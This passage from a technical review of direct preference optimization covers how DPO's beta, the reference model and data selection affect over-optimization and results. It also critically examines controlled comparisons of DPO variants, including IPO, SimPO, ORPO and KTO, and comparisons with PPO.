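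Ranking accuracy kept rising as beta fell, even after the win rate started to fall. A small beta lets the policy overturn more of the reference model's rankings, but it also allows extreme changes to individual tokens. DPO restrains the total log-ratio of a response, and this total can stay moderate while a few tokens change greatly. Liu and colleagues compared each Mistral model's average token probabilities with the reference model's and found that a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and it lost more at smaller betas, so answers generally grew longer. At a beta of 0.01, they were about 75% longer than the SFT model's.

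The choice of beta can also change which method scores higher. ORPO had scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparable setting, ahead of the 13.4% for Zephyr-β, which used DPO with a beta of 0.1. The DPO model with a beta of 0.01 scored 16.3%, higher than ORPO.

### Over-optimization within one pass

A low beta lets the policy drift further from the reference model, and beyond some distance quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against them, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

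DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO, IPO and a SLiC-style hinge loss to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with 92,000 preference pairs. They tested each loss at seven values of beta, training for one pass over the data. At four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

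For all three losses, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined as KL divergence increased. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak constraint reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the pass. Even with beta unchanged, KL divergence then kept growing and the win rate fell, so evaluating only the final model would have missed the best checkpoint.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from Gao and colleagues' work,

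$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, and the whole gain has disappeared by about 400. The formula fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, however, so the data support a hump but not this particular equation.

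Smaller models did worse under the same settings. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the other losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, as its fixed target margin would suggest. The comparison across losses is imperfect, because the same beta restrains IPO's squared loss more strongly than the logistic loss.

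Longer summaries explain only part of the decline. DPO with a length correction still over-optimized, possibly more severely. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length of a sampled summary predicted its log-ratio best in the smallest model and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

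Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among models of the same size. This casts some doubt on how Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints, since the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss may not be the best model.

Every run used the same learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of beta from that of step size. With 256 test prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the evidence is that win rates followed the same pattern across many runs. Gemma 2 2B also showed this pattern on HH-RLHF dialogues with DPO and the hinge loss.

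Rafailov and colleagues tested where the probability goes with a toy problem in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They fine-tuned the network on three of the 27 possible sequences, then trained it on one preference between two of those. Under all three losses, much of the probability ended up on a few sequences that were not in the data. Raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 or 0.5 did not prevent this. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected when many policies fit the data equally well.

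### A stronger reference model

Nothing in the loss requires the reference to be the SFT model that training starts from, and Liu and colleagues tried two stronger chat models in its place. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2 by itself and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4%. The table gives the best win rate over all values of beta tested:

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
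|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (7.6) | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B (8.5) | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each starting model did best with the reference from its own family. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained. Four combinations of model and reference are weak evidence for a general rule, and Tulu 2's advantage with the Llama 3 reference is within the margin of error. Tulu 2's failure with the Mistral reference is clearer, because it produced degenerate text at every beta of 0.1 or below. Llama 3 and Tulu 2 tokenize text differently, but this doesn't matter here because the DPO loss uses only the total log-probability of each response.

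The best beta with a well-matched stronger reference was 1, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked with the SFT model. This may be because training at a high beta pulls the policy's preference up to the reference model's and then nearly stops. When the reference differs from the starting policy, pairs no longer begin with a margin of zero. If the reference favors the preferred response by 30 in log-probability and the policy favors it by only 10, the margin at a beta of 1 is −20 and the pair's weight is almost 1. The weight falls to 0.5 once the policy also favors the response by 30, and to 0.007 at 35.

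With a large beta, DPO mostly copies how the reference model scores the recorded pairs, which makes it a kind of distillation. Mistral's final score of 20.3% was just below the reference model's 20.6%. A developer who already has a better model of the same size could start from that model instead.

Liu and colleagues also weakened the reference. Removing it, which leaves CPO's preference term without the supervised part, gave 12.8% at best, with answers twice as long as DPO's. Replacing it with the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt gave 13.6%. Both variants beat the SFT model but fell short of ordinary DPO at its best beta, so the usual reference model seems to help when no length normalization or supervised term replaces it.

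### A reference model that moves during training

Another option is to update the reference model during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as Trust-Region DPO, and Liu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that these updates improve DPO's results.

Refreshing the reference resets every margin to zero. A pair with an $h$ of 20 and a weight of 0.12 at a beta of 0.1 goes back to a weight of 0.5, and the push resumes. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again:

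$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}.$$

Two rounds at a beta of 0.1, with the reference model updated between them, therefore have the same ideal policy as one round at 0.05. Training takes a different path in each case, so updating the reference may still be more stable, but a fair test should compare it with a fixed reference and a lower beta. The original reference model also constrains the policy less with each round.

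Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied what happens if the rounds continue, mostly for IPO, with similar results for DPO. In their analysis a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and $\lambda$ is the share of responses that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source. With IPO's penalty weight $\tau$, three responses that beat each other in a circle, each by a probability of $\tfrac12 + c$, make the policy oscillate without settling if

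$$\alpha^2 + \frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1.$$

For a circle of 80% preferences, $c$ is 0.3, and we set $\tau$ to 0.1. With a fixed reference and only the policy's own responses, the left side is 3 and the policy oscillates. Taking half of the responses from a fixed source lowers the left side to 0.75, which is below the threshold. If the reference then follows the policy with an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the left side rises to 1.11 and the oscillation returns.

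Consistent preferences lead to a different failure if the reference always equals the latest policy. The best response's advantage accumulates from round to round until the policy produces nothing else. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still become very concentrated.

Chen and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations based on human ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. In each case, they updated a table of preferences among four responses for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. Of the cases they kept, 4,924 had consistent preferences and 118 had circular ones. They chose at random which quality to compare each pair of responses on, which makes circular preferences more likely. The simulations show which combinations of settings are risky, but not how soon a real model would develop problems.

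### How far apart the two responses should be

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best beta depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ in quality. They used unmodified HH-RLHF as their "low gap" data, reasoning that its paired responses are often close in quality. For "high gap" data, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the rejected ones with text from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On the low-gap data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, a higher beta tended to help.

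They argue that close pairs carry detailed information and should produce large updates, while the policy can easily overfit to pairs with an obvious gap. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote the dispreferred responses. A policy can learn to tell a dataset's answers from Pythia's by style alone, so the result may have as much to do with mixing responses from different authors as with the size of the gap.

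β-DPO adjusts beta for each batch. With $M_i$ as the implicit-reward margin of pair $i$, it sets

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\beta_0,$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the adjustment. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, a batch whose margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a beta of 0.13, and one 0.5 below gets 0.07. Wu and colleagues also tried a separate beta for every pair, but training became unstable.

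A filter limits the influence of outliers. It rates each pair by a bell curve centered on $M_0$, so a pair three standard deviations from the average gets about 1% of the rating of an average pair. Wu and colleagues regard a very large positive margin as a sign that the policy has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one as a possible labeling error. They report improvements of more than 10% for Pythia models of 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The filter's obvious drawback is that it can also give low ratings to correctly labeled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong.

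### Choosing prompts by preference variance

One experiment seems to support using the opposite kind of data. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, looked for prompts on which a model's own responses differ clearly in quality. For each prompt, they sampled five responses, scored them with a reward model, and converted each score difference into a preference probability. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half. It is zero if all the responses have the same score and can't exceed 0.25.

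Preference variance differs from the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose four responses score 4 and one scores 0. Four of the ten pairs then have a preference probability of 0.98, the other six have 0.5, and the variance is 0.09. If three responses score 4 and two score 0, six pairs have a probability of 0.98 and the variance rises to 0.14, although the gap is still 4. Because the logistic function levels off, a single extreme score affects the variance less than the gap.

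Guo and colleagues prove that preference variance limits the size of DPO's gradient on a prompt. The bound is proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves the bound. But the version of the theorem that uses the policy's implicit rewards can't describe ordinary DPO at its first step. The policy then equals the reference model, so every implied preference probability is one half and the variance is zero. The bound would therefore require a zero gradient, even though DPO gives each labeled pair a weight of 0.5 at that point. A second version uses scores from an outside reward model and adds error terms, but it is still an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt produces a large update.

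The experiments are better support. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the lowest half. The labels came from the reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
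| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

Most of these differences are small enough that each could be due to chance, but they all point in the same direction, as do the Arena-Hard results. Selecting by variance also beat selecting by the largest reward gap in all six comparisons on two other datasets, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Guo and colleagues claim that this advantage is larger when the reward model is weaker, but in their length-controlled results it was largest with the middle-sized reward model.

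Their most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's original pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 24.8%. It reached 34.3% after training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance and 32.5% after training on all of them. On Arena-Hard the scores were 30.3% and 28.8%. (Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but the scores behind them came from GPT-4, as Liu and colleagues note.)

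The smaller dataset also meant a much shorter run. Both models made two passes in batches of 32, or about 3,750 steps for 60,000 pairs and 375 for a tenth of them. Guo and colleagues checked the longer run every 2,000 steps, so they would have seen it only once before the end. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, many runs peaked in the first quarter of a single pass. The full dataset might have done as well if training had stopped after 375 steps, and a random tenth might have done nearly as well as the selected one, but the main experiment didn't test either possibility.

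The advice from Wu and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues conflicts less than it seems. β-DPO measures the margin that the policy has already learned, whereas preference variance measures how clearly an outside judge separates the responses. The policy can learn the most from a pair whose responses differ greatly in quality but have no implicit margin yet. The two papers also differ in the authorship of the responses. Guo and colleagues measured variance on responses from the model they were about to train, and in the half-and-half experiments they also trained on such responses, so the policy could not exploit a difference in authorship.

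### Which opponents a response meets

The value of a comparison also depends on the other response. Chen and colleagues show that with IPO, the choice of opponents can change which response ends up most probable, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time, so A beats both of the others. If 80% of the responses in the data are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A beats a random opponent 55% of the time and B 85% of the time, so IPO favors B. If 80% are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A wins 58.5% of the time and B 53.5%, so IPO favors A.

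Under the Bradley–Terry model this reversal can't happen, but the opponents still affect how strongly IPO separates good responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and −4. When the worst response makes up 80% of the data and the other two split the rest evenly, those two have nearly equal chances of winning, and IPO with a $\tau$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the best over the second best by 1.7. When the worst response makes up 10% of the data, the factor is 8.1. A dataset full of easy wins therefore teaches the model to avoid terrible answers, but not much about the difference between good and very good ones. Drawing more responses from the top of the ranking makes IPO separate the good responses more strongly, and also makes the policy less varied.

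### Good preferred responses or large differences

Work from 2025 differs on what makes a preference pair useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* identifies the quality of the preferred response as the main factor. According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model can still learn from two weak responses as long as one is better than the other.

The form of the loss supports the second view. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, if updates to one response don't affect others, a gradient step raises a response's probability when the response wins more often in the data than the implicit reward predicts. At the start of training the prediction is 50%, so a response becomes more likely if it is usually paired with worse ones and less likely if it is usually paired with better ones, regardless of its overall quality.

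DPO might help a policy that already writes better answers than those in its training pairs, if the policy learns the difference between the two answers in a pair and applies it to its own writing. Suppose the policy writes answers worth 7 out of 10 and trains on a pair worth 4 and 3. SFT on the better answer pulls the policy toward 4. DPO pushes it in the direction from 3 to 4, which may also improve its answers from 7 to 8 if the better answer won by being more accurate. If the better answer won mainly by being longer, the policy learns to write longer answers. Losses with a supervised term on the preferred response, such as CPO and ORPO, combine both effects, so they should depend more on the quality of the preferred responses than DPO does.

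*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also tests the effect of better preferred responses, using an SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. One model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For a second model, the preferred response was the one that a reward model scored highest among several samples from the SFT model. The second model won 52.7% of comparisons with the first. After another round of DPO, with preferred responses sampled from the second model, the resulting model won 58.6% against the first. The larger figure doesn't measure data quality alone, because this model had two rounds of DPO and the first had one.

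Even the first comparison can't settle the dispute, because the new preferred responses were better, came from the model itself and presumably stood further above the dispreferred ones. The same work illustrates the link between quality and difference with a simplified model that uses numbers in place of text. The policy draws answers from a normal distribution, and an answer is better the closer it is to a target. Two ordinary draws are 1.13 standard deviations apart on average. If the policy's center is three standard deviations from the target, the best of a very large number of draws is about three standard deviations from an ordinary one. If the center is on target, that distance is only 0.80. Choosing a better preferred answer therefore also creates a larger difference when the policy is poor, but not when it is good.

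The starting model can thus account for much of the disagreement. When the policy is weak and the preferred responses come from a stronger writer, high quality and a large difference occur together, and either may explain an experiment's result. A policy that is already better than both responses can learn only from the difference between them, and the benefit depends on whether that difference still matters among responses as good as the policy's own. Olmo 3's pairs of large-model and small-model answers combine a strong preferred response with a large difference, so their use in a released model is consistent with both views. A decisive test would vary the quality of each response separately while keeping the source of the responses, the starting model and the number of training steps fixed.

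## Controlled comparisons of the variants with one another

Papers that introduce a new preference loss nearly always report that it beats DPO. They use different starting models, datasets, judges and amounts of tuning, so nobody can combine their results into one ranking. Some comparisons don't retrain the rival methods. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), for example, most of the numbers in one comparison table come from the SimPO paper, and only the new method's results are added. A fair test trains every loss on the same data from the same starting model, tunes each with equal care, and repeats the runs.

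### How large a gain has to be

Suppose DPO wins 161 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 comparisons, or 20%, and a new loss wins 177, or 22%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between them has one of about 2.0. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. To detect a true two-point difference with 80% probability, a researcher would need about 6,500 prompts. (Both models answer the same prompts, so a paired analysis can reduce the error somewhat.)

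Scores also vary randomly between training runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports five DPO runs on one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs differed only in their seed, the number that controls random choices such as the order of the data, and their GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If 20 equally good losses were compared using one run each, and scores varied by that much, the best score would be about four points above the group's average.

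Uneven tuning can produce a gain of similar size. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, lowering beta alone raised Mistral 7B's win rate by more than two points, so a new loss can look better than DPO only because its developers left DPO's beta at the default.

The judge's bias toward long answers also produces false gains, which length control doesn't fully remove. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes PPO models that scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy". Test prompts that leak into the training data can also distort a comparison if one loss makes the model memorize recorded answers more than another does, as a loss with a supervised term might.

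### Twenty losses on arithmetic problems

Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least this large if the two losses were equally good. (AlphaPO reshapes SimPO's length-normalized score.)

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | p-value |
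|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 independent tests at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 62% even if every variant performs the same as DPO. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

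That doesn't show that the other losses perform as well as DPO. AlphaPO was labelled "not significantly different" even though it scored eight points lower. The published means and standard deviations give ORPO's lead a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, or roughly −2 to 10 after the correction. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but if both losses vary as much as DPO did, the true difference would have to be about eight points to give that chance. To establish equality, a study would need enough runs to narrow the confidence interval to differences too small to matter.

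It is also unclear whether the different seeds produced independent runs. Li discovered that the training program ignored the seed when ordering the data, and reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs reached identical final values, so they provide no more evidence than a single run. Identical models that always choose the most probable token should get identical scores, yet the results show a nonzero spread for every loss. Li may have rerun the variants after fixing the bug without updating the description.

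A smaller comparison, with three seeds per method, definitely used the corrected program. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best. This is hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about one point.

### What the arithmetic experiment tested

Li says each variant used its published defaults, but the appendix lists a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues used a beta of 2 to 2.5, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) used a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1.

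SimPO reaches its target margin when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the dispreferred response's by gamma divided by beta. At a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1, this gap is 0.5, so the preferred response's typical token must be about 1.6 times as probable as the dispreferred response's. In Li's runs the gap is 5, which requires a factor of about 148. The weight on a pair in these runs starts near 0.62 and barely falls as the responses separate, so training keeps pushing the dispreferred response down, much as it did with the unlikelihood baseline that produced repetitive text in the original DPO experiments. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is therefore weak evidence about how it performs with sensible settings.

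Some of the other losses may not match their names either. Li describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient", but the name stands for exact preference optimization. Li lists ODPO as online DPO, but ODPO usually means DPO with an offset, which requires a larger margin when one response is much better. These may be mistakes only in the table, but they make it less certain which losses the program implemented. Li also reports unstable training for β-DPO and two other variants.

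The runs were also short, since the listed configuration implies only 150 updates each. Near the start of training, smooth losses that use a reference model change the model in almost the same way on a given preference pair, so they would look alike after a short run even if they diverged later.

ORPO and DPO-Positive, the two highest scorers, both have loss terms that help keep the probability of the preferred response high. This could help in mathematics, where few alternative answers are correct. But CPO also has a supervised term and gained less, so the pattern is only suggestive.

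### Does model size reverse the ranking?

Li's most surprising claim is that SimPO goes from last place at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to first place at 7 billion. The result depends on how strictly the program reads the answers. Strict scoring requires a set format, while flexible scoring also accepts answers in other formats. The 7B scores on GSM8K, in percent, were:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
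|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible scoring, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. With strict scoring, SimPO leads by only 2.0 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points with 1,319 test problems, not counting variation between training runs.

The 3B scores depend even more on format. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Training lowered the flexible score to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO, although SFT and DPO raised the strict score.

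Li trained the 7B models only with low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that change during training while the original weights stay frozen. To check whether the adapters caused the reversal, Li compared them with full fine-tuning at 3B and found little difference. However, the adapter scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04% and 6.90%, match those from the original full fine-tuning runs to the second decimal, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Li did not run full fine-tuning at 7B, so the effects of adapters and model size cannot be fully separated.

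Li also tested the 1.5B models trained on arithmetic on MATH. Five methods, including one that used online reinforcement learning, scored within 0.54 points of one another, between 26.5% and 27.0%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mostly on the task used for training. The small spread could equally mean that a short training run on easier problems barely affected MATH performance under any method.

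### Eight losses with a search for each

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned every loss they compared. They tried at least six values of beta for each, usually with three or four learning rates. They trained Llama models on UltraFeedback and Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama models and average accuracy on six math benchmarks for Qwen, in percent:

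| Loss | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, mean of best three settings | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, modified | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| ASFT, modified | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

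DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the other four losses pointwise, because they push each response's score up or down separately. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise losses perform too similarly to rank, given standard errors of about 0.8, but they beat the pointwise losses by an average of five points. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B.

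On easier or harder tasks, the division mostly disappeared. In Reddit summarization with the 3B model, summaries produced after training with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90–93% of comparisons, and those produced with ASFT did so in 87%. On the math benchmarks, the two groups performed similarly at 7 billion parameters and differed more clearly at 14 billion.

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings by their benchmark scores, which favors losses that had one lucky run. ORPO's first place at 8 billion parameters looks like an example, because it drops to fourth when the average covers its three best settings. Pairwise losses keep their advantage under the same averaging. Trying more settings doesn't explain the advantage either, since NCA, a pointwise loss, had 36 main combinations of settings on Llama 8B, compared with 18 for DPO and seven for SimPO.

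ORPO and ASFT needed substantial changes to compete with DPO. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the single-stage form of ORPO that Hong and colleagues proposed scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Moving its supervised term into a separate SFT stage raised this to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In the main Llama 8B comparison, adding an adjustable beta improved ORPO by a further 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3.

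### Why separate scores might be worse

As in the derivation of BCO, shifting both scores by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but can lower a pointwise one. Pointwise training can therefore make such shifts even when the two responses are already ranked correctly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up a model's limited capacity. They tested the idea with tiny networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. When some prompts had uniformly higher scores, pointwise losses did worse than pairwise losses in networks of intermediate size but matched them in larger ones. Without this bias, the two kinds of loss performed equally well. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but a network with three hidden units is far simpler than a language model.

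The grouping is also inexact, because Cal-DPO combines a pairwise term with targets for each response. A more direct test used AlphaPO's score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. On Qwen 7B, the difference was only 0.2 points.

### Broader searches and fixed settings

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms, by their own count, in more than 3,500 runs. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight on the KL term and one setting specific to the algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the best versions against the SFT model on 200 prompts. The win rates for the direct methods, in percent, were:

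| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Direct reward optimization (DRO) learns from one rated response at a time. With 200 prompts, two methods need to differ by about ten points for the difference to stand out from sampling error. IPO's 18-point deficit on dialogue is large enough, but GPO's five-point deficit on summaries could be due to chance.

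The judge was about 70% accurate. If its errors were random, even a model that truly won every comparison would score 70%, and DPO's 69% would imply a true win rate of 97.5%. One online method scored 75%, so the judge's errors can't have been random at that rate on these comparisons. It may have been biased toward some algorithms.

Spangher and colleagues also ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so their result doesn't show how offline DPO compares with the rest. Their hyperparameter search for DPO included a "beta" of zero, which would give the ordinary DPO loss no gradient, so the parameter must mean something different in their implementation.

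In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi and colleagues instead trained all models for one epoch with the same peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the same beta of 0.1. Identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same beta has different effects in different losses. On Llama 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues' best beta was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. They also point out that Saeidi and colleagues tested only one model size and left out ORPO. Li notes that the study did not repeat runs with different seeds or correct for multiple comparisons.

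### Differences that recur

Subtracting DPO's score from each rival's makes the disagreements easier to see. A positive number means that the other loss scored higher, in percentage points:

| Experiment | IPO | SimPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | +2.6 | −11.5 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| Li, Qwen 7B, GSM8K, strict | −2.5 | +2.0 | – | −3.6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 (modified) | – |
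| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 7B, math average | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.5 (modified) | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 14B, math average | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 (modified) | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, summaries | 0 | – | – | −12 |
| Spangher and colleagues, Gemma 2B, dialogue | −18 | – | – | −10 |

No variant beats DPO in every comparison. SimPO ranked first at 7 billion parameters, but it scored below DPO in the closest comparison, where Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The model scored 78.9% on GSM8K with SimPO and 83.0% with DPO. Their best beta for SimPO was 20, which is 200 times Li's value. It was also the highest they tried, so an even higher value might have worked better.

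SimPO's advantage over DPO on chat benchmarks shrinks when DPO gets a wider hyperparameter search. Meng and colleagues reported a 3.8-point lead for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Base. In a similar setup with Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a 0.8-point lead, which is within the margin of error.

The more consistent difference is between pairwise losses, which compare two responses, and pointwise losses, which judge each response separately. KTO, a pointwise loss, did clearly worse than DPO in Spangher and colleagues' experiments and on most of the paired data that Jung and colleagues used, and the pointwise losses also did worse on Llama 8B. Li's 1.5B result is an exception, and BCO, another pointwise loss, roughly matched DPO on paired data. A developer who already has pairs therefore has some reason to use a pairwise loss, but not enough evidence to expect a particular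 variant to beat well-tuned DPO.

Losses without a reference model also seem more sensitive to poor settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, were more stable across learning rates and values of beta, and did better when the SFT stage used only 1–5% of the conversations. With good settings and enough SFT, the best scores with and without a reference model were about the same.

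## Controlled comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Switching between well-tuned pairwise losses rarely changes a model's scores by more than a point or two. Switching from a fixed dataset to online reinforcement learning can change them more, but how much depends on the task and on how well the researchers ran PPO. The first comparisons, from 2023, favored DPO, but those from 2024 mostly favored PPO, narrowly on general chat and by a wide margin on programming problems.

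### The original DPO tests

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they could measure. GPT-2 Large completed film reviews from their opening words, and a sentiment classifier both labeled the training pairs and scored the model's completions. They plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model for 22 training runs with various methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score instead of a learned reward model.

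The comparison with PPO trained on the true reward is better evidence about PPO than about DPO. The ideal RLHF policy for the true reward has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so DPO could at best have matched it. Since DPO outperformed PPO, PPO must have stopped well short of its optimum, even though the researchers had normalized its rewards and tuned its settings further.

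For summarizing Reddit posts, DPO and PPO both started from the same six-billion-parameter GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens). At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of GPT-J without any fine-tuning, while DPO's was much steadier. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

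People who compared the two models' Reddit summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about three points, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. When GPT-4 judged the same matchup, DPO's win rate was 54% if the prompt also asked for conciseness and 47% if it didn't, so a four-point lead under one such prompt is weak evidence.

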